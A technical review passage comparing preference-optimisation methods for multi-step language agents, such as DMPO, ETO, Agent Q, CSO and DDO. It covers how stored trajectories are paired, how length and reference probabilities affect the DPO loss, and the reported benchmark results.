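Dividing each sum by its number of steps gives −0.2 for both attempts and a margin of zero, which is correct here. But averages do not satisfy the equation for R(τ) above. If training raises the log-probability of one decisive action by 1 nat and leaves the others unchanged, the sum rises by 1 regardless of length, while the average rises by 0.2 in a 5-step attempt and only 0.05 in a 20-step one. Averaging removes a reward for drift but undervalues good decisions in long attempts.

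### DMPO and its argument

Direct Multi-turn Preference Optimization (DMPO) tries to derive a length correction from first principles. In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue that Z cannot cancel over many steps because it depends on the history. The derivation above shows that Z does cancel when the environment is deterministic and both attempts start from the same place.

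Their solution is to change the penalty. The usual objective penalises unusual choices at each history. DMPO penalises unusual *occupancy*, d(h, a), which is the share of its steps that the agent spends taking action a at history h, with later steps discounted by a factor γ below 1. The formula for the best occupancy looks familiar:

$$d^*(h,a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,d_{\text{ref}}(h,a)\,\exp\!\big(r(h,a)/\beta\big),$$

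where r is the reward for a single step. Here one Z covers all histories. A longer attempt still contains more copies of log Z, so Shi and colleagues divide each attempt's discounted reward by the sum of its discount factors. Every attempt then contains exactly one log Z, and the two cancel.

The occupancy of a late action includes the probability of every action that led to it, so early actions enter the total many times. Collecting the terms gives the trajectory-level loss with each ρ_t multiplied by the weight

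$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^{\,t-1}-\gamma^{\,T}}{1-\gamma^{\,T}}.$$

The first action always has weight 1, and later actions have smaller weights. The weights fall in a straight line to 1/T at the last action when γ is close to 1, while only the first action counts when γ is close to 0.

The argument has a serious gap, which Shi and colleagues partly acknowledge when they write that the optimum may not be achievable. Suppose that choosing a restaurant leads to a page with only a confirm button, and that only confirming earns a reward. Apart from the discount, the agent then confirms as often as it chooses a restaurant, whatever its policy. But before rescaling, the formula for d\* multiplies the frequency of confirming by e^{1/β}, about 22,000 at β = 0.1, and leaves the frequency of choosing a restaurant unchanged. No policy can produce this mismatch. Shi and colleagues call the loss a good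 approximation but give no bound on the error.

Length normalisation also assumes that judges compare average reward per step, which does not follow from the objective. A scorer that gives 1 for a completed booking and 0 otherwise scores a success in 20 steps the same as a success in 5, whereas averaging per step would give it a quarter of the score. In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) criticise the normalisation as unproved and object that DMPO counts the discount twice, once in the occupancy and once in the comparison of attempts. The second objection is weaker because the single-step reward r contains no discount, so a judge who compares discounted totals would apply it exactly once.

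The weights also do not remove the effect of length, because their sum grows with T. With γ close to 1, they add up to about (T + 1)/2, which is 3 for the short attempt and 10.5 for the long one.

| Weighting of the log-ratios | Winner, 5 steps | Loser, 20 steps | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −1.00 | −4.00 | 3.00β |
| DMPO, γ close to 1 | −0.60 | −2.10 | 1.50β |
| DMPO, γ = 0.9 | −0.56 | −1.45 | 0.89β |
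| DMPO, γ = 0.5 | −0.37 | −0.40 | 0.03β |
| Average per step | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |

DMPO resists uniform drift well only when γ is small, and it then pays little attention to anything after the first few actions.

Shi and colleagues used expert trajectories as winners and the agent's own attempts as losers. They tested on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. When the losers included attempts full of repeated actions and meaningless words, DMPO beat trajectory-level DPO in eight of ten comparisons across two 7-billion-parameter models. Most gaps were small. On WebShop, Llama 2 scored 0.666 with DMPO and 0.641 with DPO. On familiar ALFWorld tasks, it scored lower with DMPO, at 0.433 against 0.474. After they removed the repetitive and meaningless attempts, Llama 2 with DMPO scored 0.701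 on WebShop, against 0.698 with ETO, an earlier method that alternates exploration with trajectory-level DPO. DMPO's lead over ETO was wider on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, at 0.724 against 0.685.

The most direct test of length divided the degenerate losing trajectories into three groups by maximum length, with equal numbers of pairs in each. DPO's score on ScienceWorld fell quickly as the losing trajectories got longer, while DMPO's held steady. The best γ was small when the losing trajectories were degenerate and larger when they were not. Both findings are consistent with the idea that the late steps of a bad attempt teach little, so DMPO helps by giving them less weight. This benefit does not depend on the occupancy argument.

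Other teams' results are mixed. Ma and colleagues compared the methods on SOTOPIA, where agents negotiate and cooperate in conversation, and found DMPO and ETO about equal, at 5.43 and 5.45. Their own method, which scored 5.63, cuts a segment of equal length from each attempt, starting at the first turn where the two differ. When they made the losing segment longer than the winning one, with 3 turns against 1 or 5 against 3, training collapsed and the model could no longer converse normally. When the winning segment was longer, training did not collapse, but the results were worse than with equal lengths. This matches the drift example, since a longer losing segment lets the policy lower the loss by making everything less probable.

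The loss that Ma and colleagues present as a rigorous repair of DMPO weights every step equally, although their equations imply weights that fall from step to step, as in DMPO. The printed loss is trajectory-level DPO on two short segments, and the case for it is the cancellation described earlier. That cancellation is incomplete because the segments stop before the conversations end, so the values of the segments' last histories remain.

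Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used DMPO in *LiteCoder-Terminal* to train a 4-billion-parameter agent. They ran the agent twice in each of 602 command-line environments and trained it on the pairs of runs whose scores differed. The trained agent scored higher than its fine-tuned starting version on Terminal Bench 2.0 and Terminal Bench Pro. This supports training on such pairs, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from DMPO's weights rather than from preference training in general.

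### Comparing two actions from the same history

Trajectory-level losses have another weakness that no length correction removes. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) notes that every action in an attempt receives the same supervision, whatever it contributed. If the booking agent finds the right restaurant, date and time but enters the wrong party size, the loss lowers the probability of all its actions, including the correct ones. Over many pairs, the correct actions should also appear in winning attempts, and the increases and decreases in their probability should roughly cancel, but this takes a lot of data.

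*Step-level DPO* compares two actions taken from the same history h. The margin is β times the difference between their two log-ratios. Since both actions share h, they also share V(h), which cancels just as Z did for a single prompt:

$$\beta\big(\rho^*(a_w\mid h)-\rho^*(a_l\mid h)\big)=Q(h,a_w)-Q(h,a_l).$$

This equation holds even in a random environment, because Q already averages over the pages that might follow. The number of steps doesn't matter either, since each side of the comparison has only one step.

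Putta and colleagues build Agent Q on a theorem of this form. Suppose that at every history the probability of preferring one action to another is σ of the difference between their Q values. Then the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(a\mid h)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)\,\exp\!\big(Q(h,a)/\beta\big),$$

which they identify with the optimal policy. The first part is the single-prompt result with Q in place of the reward, and it holds for any numbers Q whatsoever. The claim of optimality holds only for the Q defined above, which assumes that the agent will act optimally, penalties included, for the rest of the task.

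Putta and colleagues adapted their result from a more modest one in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024). That paper defines Q as the chance of success when some chosen policy finishes the solution, and treats the choice of that policy as a design decision. It proves that DPO then matches *advantage-weighted* training, in which the model imitates its own steps, with more weight on those that have higher advantages. This improves on the starting policy but does not necessarily lead to the best one.

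In practice, Agent Q estimates an action's Q-value as a weighted average of two estimates. The first is the success rate of search attempts that took the action, with the current policy choosing the remaining steps. The second comes from the model's own ranking of the candidate actions. Neither estimate assumes that the agent acts optimally after that action.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, give a small example of what can go wrong. Going left earns 0.1 for certain. Going right leads to a second choice, where the reference policy earns 1 only 5% of the time and otherwise 0. If the reference policy finishes the trajectory, going left is worth 0.1 and going right is worth 0.05. But an agent that goes right can also learn to make the second choice well, so the optimal Q of going right is 0.70 at β = 0.1.

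If the reference policy goes each way half the time, a policy built on the reference policy's Q goes left 62% of the time and gets an average reward of 0.44. The optimal policy goes right 99.8% of the time and gets 0.997. As β approaches zero, the first policy's probability of going left approaches 1 and its average reward approaches 0.1. Zhou and colleagues tested both kinds of Q on mathematics problems, using each to steer an unchanged Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, accuracy was 78.4% with the optimal Q and 77.8% with the reference policy's Q. The optimal Q also kept the output closer to the starting model's, with a divergence of 2.65 rather than 6.39. On MATH, accuracy was 27.1% with the optimal Q and 24.9% with the reference policy's Q.

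The problem is milder when scores are only 0 or 1. If the environment is deterministic and the reference policy succeeds with probability p after an action, the optimal Q of that action is β log(1 − p + p·e^{1/β}). This rises with p, so ranking actions by success rate gives the correct order, but the gaps between them are still wrong. With success rates of 0.5 and 0.4 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better action by 1.25, whereas weighting by exp(p/β) multiplies them by 2.7. The optimal change is smaller because later choices will improve too. In a random environment, even the order can be wrong. For example, the values in the left-or-right example stay the same if going left means joining a waiting list that yields a table one time in ten, whatever the agent does.

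Agent Q also departs from the theorem in how it labels pairs. If two actions are worth 0.7 and 0.5, the theorem requires the better one to win 55% of comparisons, but Agent Q always labels it the winner if the gap exceeds a threshold. As with pairs that have only one label, no finite margin fits, so the formula with exp(Q/β) describes the direction of training better than its end point.

Step-level comparison can still help a lot. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, pairing whole correct solutions with whole incorrect ones did not improve on supervised fine-tuning, even after tuning β. Cutting off each failed solution at its worst step, as judged by trial completions, matched supervised fine-tuning on eight times as many problems. Those completions came from a best-of-five policy, which makes five tries and keeps the best. In the left-or-right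 example, best-of-five raises the value of going right from 0.05 to 0.23, which ranks the actions correctly.

Repeated training can also correct a poor Q. Once the agent has learned the second choice, going right succeeds almost every time in new attempts, so the next round of pairs reverses the earlier preference. But a replay buffer may still hold the old pairs. Their step-level labels can go out of date because the judgement that left is better than right was true only of the agent that made it, whereas the final score of a past attempt stays correct.

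## How are stored trajectories turned into preference pairs?

A replay buffer holds past trajectories and their scores, but the DPO loss needs pairs of preferred and rejected examples. The rule for choosing pairs also determines which actions share the credit for a success or the blame for a failure. Pairs of whole trajectories can be built from the buffer alone. Most methods that compare single actions also need new runs in the environment to show where a different action would have led.

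### Success against failure on the same task

The coarsest rule pairs two attempts at the same task and labels the higher-scoring one as preferred. This rule requires the buffer to store only the request and each attempt's text and final score.

Two attempts at a task form a preference pair only if their scores differ. If the agent succeeds at a task with probability p, two independent attempts have different scores with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% for a task the agent solves half the time, but about 10% at p = 0.95 and 4% at p = 0.02. Training therefore concentrates on tasks of medium difficulty. A replay buffer widens this range slightly because it may contain earlier versions' failures on tasks the current agent always solves. However, those failures show mistakes the agent no longer makes.

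Scoring errors also do more harm when tasks are hard. Suppose the agent completes 2% of a difficult kind of booking, and the scorer passes every success but also 5% of the failures. About 71% of the trajectories it passes as winners are then failures.

In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) used expert trajectories to make up for the shortage of successes. Their method, Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization (ETO), begins with SFT on a fixed set of these trajectories. The agent then attempts each training task once, and ETO pairs its attempt with the expert's attempt at the same task, so even a task the agent never solves gives a pair. If both attempts complete the task, ETO drops the pair. After training with trajectory-level DPO, the new agent explores the same tasks again and becomes the reference policy for the next round.

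The table shows average rewards, multiplied by 100, for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

| Test set | SFT on expert trajectories | SFT with the agent's own successes added | PPO | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 63.1 | 63.6 | 64.2 | 67.4 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 67.4 | 71.6 | 59.4 | 73.8 |
| ScienceWorld, new variations | 53.0 | 54.3 | 51.7 | 65.0 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 60.0 | 62.9 | 22.1 | 68.6 |
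| ALFWorld, new variations | 67.2 | 66.4 | 29.1 | 72.4 |

ETO did best on all five test sets, and its lead over SFT with added successes suggests that the failures carried useful information. The PPO column is weaker evidence because PPO is sensitive to its settings, and the agent's drop from 60.0 to 22.1 suggests a failed training run more than a limit of the method.

On WebShop and ScienceWorld, ETO improved the agent for two rounds and made it worse from the third round on. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and the second left the agent below its SFT starting point. Song and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, because every round reuses the same tasks and expert trajectories.

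They also tried WebShop without an expert, which is closer to the situation of an agent that has only its own buffer. An untrained Llama 2 scored 17.9. Training it on pairs of its own better and worse attempts lowered the score to 12.5. SFT on its own best attempts instead raised the score to 48.4, and training on pairs after that SFT raised it to 51.2. Apparently, an agent that rarely does well has to imitate its successes before training on pairs helps much.

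Like any trajectory-level loss, ETO treats every action in a failed trajectory as contributing to the failure. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect assumes the agent went wrong from its first action. On WebShop, they tested a version that labels individual actions. The agent followed the expert's path up to some step, then chose the next action itself, and that action received a label based on the final reward. With ETO's usual settings, the score fell to 8.3. A much lower learning rate and a larger β raised it to 62.8, no better than SFT. They suspect that the final reward did not measure the quality of a single action accurately enough.

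### What success–failure pairs teach

A single decision illustrates the preference that such pairs produce. Suppose that action A leads to success 80% of the time and action B 50%, and that the starting policy picks each half the time, so it succeeds 65% of the time. Out of 100 recorded attempts, 50 use A, with 40 successes and 10 failures, and 50 use B, with 25 of each. If every success is paired with every failure, A beats B in 40 × 25 = 1,000 pairs, and B beats A in 25 × 10 = 250. The remaining 1,025 pairs compare an action with itself, so their margin is always zero and they have no effect.

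A therefore wins four times as often as it loses. This is the ratio of the two actions' *odds* of success, which are 0.8/0.2 = 4 for A and 0.5/0.5 = 1 for B. Sarangi and Sinha (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, prove the general result. If the starting policy generated the data and also serves as the reference policy, the exact optimum of DPO is

$$\pi(a\mid h)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)\left(\frac{Q(h,a)}{1-Q(h,a)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

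where Q is the action's success rate. The implied reward is the logarithm of the odds, as in the earlier two-button example. SFT on successes instead multiplies each action's starting probability by Q itself, because an action that succeeds more often takes up a larger share of the successes.

| Training | Probability of A | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 65% |
| SFT on successes | 62% | 68.5% |
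| DPO, β = 5 | 57% | 67% |
| DPO, β = 1 | 80% | 74% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | nearly 100% | 80% |

In this example, DPO beats SFT on successes if β is below about 2.95. For any two actions, the threshold is the log of their odds ratio divided by the log of the ratio of their success rates. It is always above 1, so ETO's values of β, 0.1 and 0.5, are well below it.

Random scoring errors weaken the preference for A. If the scorer gets 10% of attempts wrong in either direction, it marks A as successful 74% of the time and B still 50%, so a policy trained with DPO at β = 1 picks A 74% of the time instead of 80%. Systematic errors are worse, because a scorer that always misses a wrong party size marks otherwise correct attempts with that mistake as successes.

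When β is too large, adding an SFT term to the loss does not help, whatever its weight. The SFT term is at its minimum at the policy SFT would produce, so its gradient there is zero, and only the preference pairs determine whether the optimum lies above or below that point. Subtracting a fixed offset from the margin inside the sigmoid helps, because minimizing the loss then requires a larger margin in favor of the preferred trajectory. In the example with β = 5, an offset of about 1.2 is enough to match SFT.

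Sarangi and Sinha generalise this to a family of losses that combine pairs with SFT on successes. At a single decision, the combination beats SFT alone if the offset and the weight on the SFT term both exceed thresholds that depend on the task. The gain grows with the variance in success rates among the actions that SFT would choose. If every action either always succeeds or always fails, the gain is zero because SFT on successes already succeeds every time.

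WebShop and ALFWorld always respond to the same actions in the same way, so a whole attempt, treated as one action, either always succeeds or always fails. With unlimited data, imitating successful attempts would therefore work perfectly. ETO's lead over SFT must come from something the theory leaves out, such as having only a few thousand attempts or using the same model parameters for every task.

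The theory also assumes that training reaches the exact DPO optimum, which can never be worse than the starting policy. In an experiment in the same paper, Sarangi and Sinha fine-tuned a model that retrieves passages for search queries, with relevance scores from a second model as the reward. From the weakest of three starting points, plain DPO lowered the average reward from 0.530 to 0.490, so training did not reach that optimum. SFT on successes raised the reward to 0.647, and the best combined loss raised it to 0.684.

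### When winners and losers come from different policies

The policy's action frequencies cancel out of the formula only because the same policy produced both the successes and the failures. ETO takes its winners mostly from an expert, so the implied reward at a single decision is the logarithm of a ratio: how often the expert takes an action, divided by how often that action appears among the agent's failures. This rewards any habit that distinguishes the expert's text from the agent's, even if the habit has no effect on the task.

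A replay buffer can cause the same problem without an expert. Suppose an early version of the booking agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts and a late version in 80%. The late version also opens its thoughts with a harmless phrase in 80% of attempts, and the early version does so in 20%. With 100 attempts from each, the phrase appears in 68 of the 100 successes and 32 of the 100 failures. Among pairs that differ in the phrase, the attempt containing it is preferred about 4.5 times as often as it is rejected, so DPO makes the phrase more likely. If the pairing rule only compares attempts by the same version, the attempt containing the phrase is preferred exactly as often as it is rejected. This rule produces fewer pairs, especially when the buffer holds a few attempts from each of many versions.

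### Why one-step guarantees fail over many steps

Sarangi and Sinha also show that the advantage over SFT can disappear when a task has several steps, even if every pair compares two actions from the same history. In one instance of their counterexample, one action ends the task and succeeds 90% of the time. The other leads to a choice between a button that always works and one that never does. The old agent presses the working button only 10% of the time, so this second action succeeds only 10% of the time in the buffer.

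DPO at β = 1 cuts the probability of the alternative from 50% to about 1%. But the alternative would succeed every time once training has also taught the agent to press the working button. SFT on successes cuts the alternative's probability only to 10% and ends with a success rate of 91%, compared with 90% for DPO. The full construction adds a second kind of task, on which weaker pressure from the pairs does harm. It sets the proportions so that the combined loss does worse than SFT at every offset and every finite weight.

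The difference is small, and the example was built to produce it, so it does not suggest that pairs usually do harm. It does show that there is no general guarantee against harm, for the same reason as the earlier left-or-right example. Even over many steps, though, the exact optimum is guaranteed to do at least as well as the policy that generated the data, as long as that policy is also the reference.

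### Pairing steps by their position

Step-level DPO needs two different actions that follow the same history. A replay buffer rarely contains such pairs because stored attempts soon reach different pages. Matching actions by step number, such as the fourth action of a good attempt with the fourth action of a bad one, therefore usually compares actions that follow different histories.

*Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay, 2026) applies this rule to prior authorisation, an insurer's approval of a medical procedure before it takes place. At each step, the agent either retrieves one of ten candidate passages from the coverage rules or stops. A rule-based judge then decides the request using only the retrieved passages. The agent's reward is 1 for a correct decision or −1 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for each passage retrieved. The agent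 is a small neural network, not a language model, and it learns from 2,000 stored episodes generated by simple hand-written policies.

The rule takes an episode with a higher return and one with a lower return and pairs their actions at every depth that both reached. Using the earlier result that β times an optimal log-ratio equals Q − V, the correct margin for such a pair is

$$\big[Q(h_w,a_w)-V(h_w)\big]-\big[Q(h_l,a_l)-V(h_l)\big].$$

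The two values V belong to different histories and no longer cancel. The margin should therefore compare how good each action was for its own situation, but the label records which episode ended better. Suppose the winning episode already had all the evidence after three passages and wasted its fourth step on an irrelevant one, while the losing episode had found nothing useful and picked the best passage available. Training on this pair then favors the wasted step over the good one. The stated rule also doesn't require both episodes to concern the same request, so an episode can win because its request was easier.

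The agent still decided 92% of test requests correctly, taking 10.6 steps on average. Plain imitation of the stored episodes also reached 92%, but it always used all 20 permitted steps. According to Sharifullin and colleagues, DPO on whole episodes did not work on test episodes longer than those in the data, which had three to eight steps.

The pairs improved efficiency rather than accuracy. Accuracy was 79.5% at β = 0.5, which let the policy move furthest from imitation, and rose to 85.5% at β = 1 and 92% at β = 3, though training also ran longer at the larger values. The task is also unusually forgiving, because passages are useful in almost any order and the main thing to learn is when to stop. On a booking site, by contrast, the fifth action may set the time in one attempt and close an advertisement in another. Sharifullin and colleagues warn that in other tasks, good steps in winning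 episodes may not be preferable on their own.

### Branches from one restored history

The sounder way to get two actions from one history is to return to that history and try a different action. Agent Q does this with a tree search, whose scoring the next section explains. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, start from successful attempts. They pick several steps spread along each one, restore the environment to each step, and ask a stronger model for actions that differ from the recorded action. The stronger model then continues from each alternative to the end of the attempt, and the outcome becomes the label. Each chosen step yields branches that share a history, some successful and some not.

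This requires an environment that can return to an intermediate state, as well as a record of past attempts. The method skips any state it cannot restore. A simulator can usually restore states, but on a live booking site the method can only replay the same clicks, which may not restore the state if someone else has since booked the table.

Restoring states also changes which decisions the pairs cover. When Ko and colleagues formed pairs from separately sampled attempts, 79% of the comparisons fell within the first fifth of the trajectory. With restored states, 56% fell in the second half. They trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows instructions, and on BabaIsAI, a puzzle game where the agent can change the rules. Ordinary DPO had a higher success rate with branches from restored states than with pairs from separate attempts, by 8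 percentage points on BabyAI and 16 on BabaIsAI.

Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO) also changes the loss. It keeps the usual DPO loss for pairs of a successful and a failed branch. The usual rule makes no pair from two successful branches, but DDO pairs them to stop the agent from settling on a single route, so that it has an alternative if one is blocked. For each pair of successful branches, DDO sets target odds, which by default are the square root of the reference policy's odds. If the reference policy takes one working route four times as often as another, the target is twice as often, and the loss raises or lowers the policy's odds towards that target. DDO had the highest success rate and found the widest range of successful routes among the methods that Ko and colleagues compared on BabyAI, BabaIsAI and WebShop.

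Branches assign credit much more precisely than whole attempts do, but a model with 122 billion parameters completed them, so a branch can count as successful even if the small agent would fail to finish it. The starting attempts add another bias. They all succeeded, so the recorded action can beat or tie with an alternative but never lose to it. If a mediocre action succeeded by luck and a better alternative failed by bad luck, the pair trains the model toward the wrong preference, and no pair from that step can correct it.

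### Steps that flip the outcome

Critical Step Optimization (CSO) instead starts from failed attempts and looks for steps where a different action would have led to success. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests it on an 8-billion-parameter agent that answers research questions by searching the web and using other tools. At every step of a failed attempt, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposes five alternative actions and scores them, along with the agent's own action, from 0 to 1. A step becomes a candidate if the agent's action scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.

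CSO then verifies each candidate by replacing the agent's action with a high-scoring alternative and letting the agent, not the stronger model, finish the attempt. The alternative becomes a winner and the original action a loser only if the agent now reaches the correct answer. This avoids DDO's problem of routes that the agent cannot complete. The loss excludes the rest of the failed attempt, so it doesn't penalize the correct steps there.

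The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 103 text-only questions from GAIA, a test of multi-step research, and scores on the 100 tasks of XBench-DeepSearch.

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter agent | GAIA | XBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.9 | 23.0 |
| ETO | 38.9 | 22.0 |
| Step-level DPO on model scores, without verification | 38.9 | 25.0 |
| IPR, with step-level pairs based on outcomes | 44.6 | 24.0 |
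| CSO | 49.5 | 29.0 |

On GAIA, CSO leads SFT by 14 questions but IPR by only five. Li and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces noise from the agent's randomness but not from the small set of 103 questions. They also compared the methods over several rounds on the easiest GAIA questions. As in its original results, ETO improved at first and then fell below the SFT agent by the third round, while CSO reached 61.5% in the second round and stayed there.

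Verification improved accuracy more than the initial scoring did. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on 4,126 unverified pairs gave 43.6% on GAIA, while training on the 671 pairs that passed verification gave 49.5%. Verifying alternatives without the initial scoring gave 1,967 pairs and 48.5%. The scoring step therefore discarded about two-thirds of the pairs that would have passed verification, with no visible loss of accuracy. The paper's headline claim that CSO needs supervision at only 16% of steps appears to come from dividing 671 by 4,126. If so, 16% is the share of proposed pairs that passed verification, not a share of all steps.

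Using the agent's own successful actions as winners, instead of the stronger model's, lowered the GAIA score to 42.7%. This comparison matters more for an agent that has only its own buffer. It kept about half of the improvement over SFT, and the rest depended on having access to a stronger model.

CSO limits the number of extra runs by launching them only from candidate steps. For one round over 123,000 training tasks, Li and colleagues report that CSO used about 168 million tokens, excluding those used to sample the agent's own attempts. Scoring every step without verification took 141 million, and sampling ETO's expert trajectories took 212 million. These figures leave out the time spent waiting for websites, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation of verification.

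CSO starts from failures, so it produces no pairs for tasks that the agent always solves. It also produces none for tasks where correcting one action is not enough because the agent fails again later. A verified flip from failure to success can also be luck. Suppose that from some history the agent would succeed 30% of the time whichever action it took. If CSO tests all five alternatives, there is an 83% chance that at least one will succeed, and CSO will then record a critical step where there was none. CSO requires the original action to have a low score, which gives some protection to the extent that the scorer is reliable. Rerunning the original action several times would be a more direct check, since it would show how often the agent recovers without correction, but CSO does not do this.

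## How does training from the replay buffer work, and what do stored probabilities change?

Agent Q gets its preference pairs from a tree search and stores the attempts in a replay buffer, along with the probability the model assigned to each action when generating it. The DPO loss requires a reference probability for every winner and loser, and Putta and colleagues use the stored probabilities. This saves memory because training no longer has to hold a second copy of the model. It also changes which policy minimises the loss once several versions of the agent have added attempts to the buffer.

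### One round of Agent Q

A round begins with a batch of tasks, such as booking requests. For each task, the agent builds a tree whose nodes are histories and whose branches are actions. At each node, the current policy proposes several candidate actions. The search chooses among them with UCB1, a standard rule that adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\left[Q(h,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{1+N(h,a)}}\,\right].$$

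Here Q(h, a) is the success rate so far of attempts that took action a, N counts visits, and the constant c sets the size of the bonus. Suppose the search has passed through a node ten times. Action A succeeded in three of six attempts, B succeeded in one of three, and C failed in its only attempt. With c = 1, their scores are 1.07, 1.09 and 1.07, so the search tries B again, although A has a higher success rate.

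After taking the chosen action, the current policy plays out the rest of the attempt, which ends with a reward R of 1 or 0. The search then goes back up the path and updates the average of every action on it:

$$Q(h,a)\leftarrow\frac{N(h,a)\,Q(h,a)+R}{N(h,a)+1}.$$

If the attempt succeeds, B has two successes in four attempts, and its average rises from 0.33 to 0.5. The search repeats these steps a set number of times for each task and puts the attempts in the replay buffer.

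Averages over so few attempts are noisy. If two actions both succeed half the time and the search tries each of them four times, their averages differ by at least 0.5 in 29% of cases. Agent Q mixes each average with a second estimate, which gives some information even about actions with few attempts. It asks the starting model which candidate would help most with the task, removes that candidate, and asks again until every candidate has a rank. The final value is

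$$Q(h,a)=\alpha\,Q_{\text{search}}(h,a)+(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{rank}}(h,a).$$

Suppose α is 0.5 and the model ranks B first, A second and C last, which gives them rank scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. Their final values are 0.75 for B, 0.5 for A and 0 for C. Agent Q compares every two candidates at a node and keeps the pairs whose values differ by more than a threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, it keeps B over C and A over C but not B over A, because their values differ by only 0.25. It then trains on the pairs with the step-level DPO loss discussed earlier, and the updated agent begins the next round.

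The settings in this example are invented because Putta and colleagues do not report α, the threshold, β or the number of candidates. They also do not report the buffer's size, the rule for sampling from it or the age at which attempts leave it.

The paper's account of the reference policy is also inconsistent. According to the text, the recorded probabilities make a separate reference model unnecessary, but in the pseudocode each round begins by copying the current policy into a reference policy, which the loss then uses. The two accounts agree if each round trains only on its own attempts, because the copied policy is the one that made them. They differ if training also reuses older attempts, which is the usual purpose of a replay buffer.

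### What the experiments measured

Putta and colleagues tested Agent Q on WebShop and on the live OpenTable site. For WebShop they used xLAM-v0.1-r, a version of Mixtral 8x7B already trained for agent tasks. That model never completed an OpenTable booking, so they used Llama 3 70B there. All preference training on OpenTable started from the SFT model because the original Llama model succeeded so rarely. The table shows success rates in percent.

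| Agent | WebShop | OpenTable |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.6 | 18.6 |
| SFT on successful attempts | 31.3 | 67.2 |
| Trajectory-level DPO | 40.6 in the text, 37.5 in a figure caption | 71.8 |
| Agent Q, with values from search outcomes only | Not reported | 75.2 |
| Agent Q, full method | 0.9 points above trajectory-level DPO | 81.7 |
| Agent Q, with search at test time | 50.5 | 95.4 |

On OpenTable, SFT on 600 successful attempts produced the largest gain, 48.6 points. Agent Q's preference training added another 14.5, of which 6.5 came from the model's own ranking of the candidates, so search outcomes alone were a much weaker guide to which action was better. On WebShop, the full method barely improved on trajectory-level DPO. Putta and colleagues suggest that crediting individual actions precisely helps more on OpenTable because its tasks take about twice as many steps.

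The highest scores in both columns depend on searching at test time as well as during training. On WebShop, search alone raised the untrained starting model's success rate to 48.4%, so training contributed only about two points of the final 50.5%. The average human success rate is 50%. On OpenTable, search raised the SFT model to 84.3%, and Agent Q's training added another 11 points. An agent that searches at test time must try many routes through the site for each request, which is a serious drawback on a live booking service.

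None of these comparisons isolates the replay buffer. Putta and colleagues did not compare training with and without old attempts, or compare recorded probabilities with a frozen reference model. They also had no on-policy baseline such as PPO or GRPO. Moving from trajectory-level DPO to Agent Q changed both how the agent collected its attempts and what the loss compared. The OpenTable results are good evidence for pairs that come from search. It is unknown whether the buffer helped, so the case for recorded probabilities has to rest on how they affect the loss.

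### When one policy wrote the whole buffer

Suppose that a single version of the agent, μ, made every attempt in the buffer. For two actions from the same history, the margin with recorded probabilities is

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid h)}{\pi_\theta(a_l\mid h)}-\log\frac{\mu(a_w\mid h)}{\mu(a_l\mid h)}\right].$$

This is the ordinary DPO margin with μ as the reference policy. The loss, its gradient and its optimum are the same as if a frozen copy of μ were kept in memory. The first round of Agent Q on OpenTable fits this description, with the SFT model as μ.

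The search does not affect the equivalence. UCB1 influences which candidates the agent tries, and therefore which pairs exist, but the buffer stores the model's probability of generating each action, not the search's probability of selecting it. As the derivation of DPO showed, the reference policy does not have to match the process that generated the data.

### When several versions wrote the buffer

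After the first round, a buffer that keeps old attempts holds actions from more than one policy, and each pair has its own reference. Suppose a judge prefers action A to action B 75% of the time. The correct margin is ln 3, so at β = 1 the loss for a pair is lowest when the policy's odds of choosing A over B are three times the reference odds. An early version of the agent chose the two actions equally often, with odds of 1:1, so the loss for its pairs is lowest at odds of 3:1. A later version favoured A by 4:1, so the loss for its pairs is lowest at 12:1.

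No policy can satisfy both demands. If the buffer holds equal numbers of pairs from the two versions, the optimum is the odds r at which the predicted preferences average 75%:

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{r}{1+r}+\frac12\cdot\frac{r}{4+r}=0.75,\qquad r=\frac{5+\sqrt{73}}{2}\approx 6.8.$$

At odds of 6.8:1, the policy's predicted preference for A under the loss is 87% on the early pairs and 63% on the late ones, though the judge's preference was 75% on both. With a frozen reference whose odds are 1:1, the target is 3:1 on every pair, whichever version generated it.

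With a shared reference and enough labels, the optimum doesn't depend on how many pairs come from each policy. With recorded probabilities it does, because pairs from different policies imply different optima. The optimum is 3.6:1 if 90% of the pairs come from the early version and 10.9:1 if 90% come from the late version.

The buffer's age limit therefore affects how far the policy moves, just as β does. Deleting the early version's pairs shifts the optimum from 6.8:1 to 12:1, even though the judge's preferences stay the same. A developer who enlarges the buffer to get more data also keeps the agent closer to its past versions, perhaps without meaning to. The omission of buffer settings from Agent Q therefore matters.

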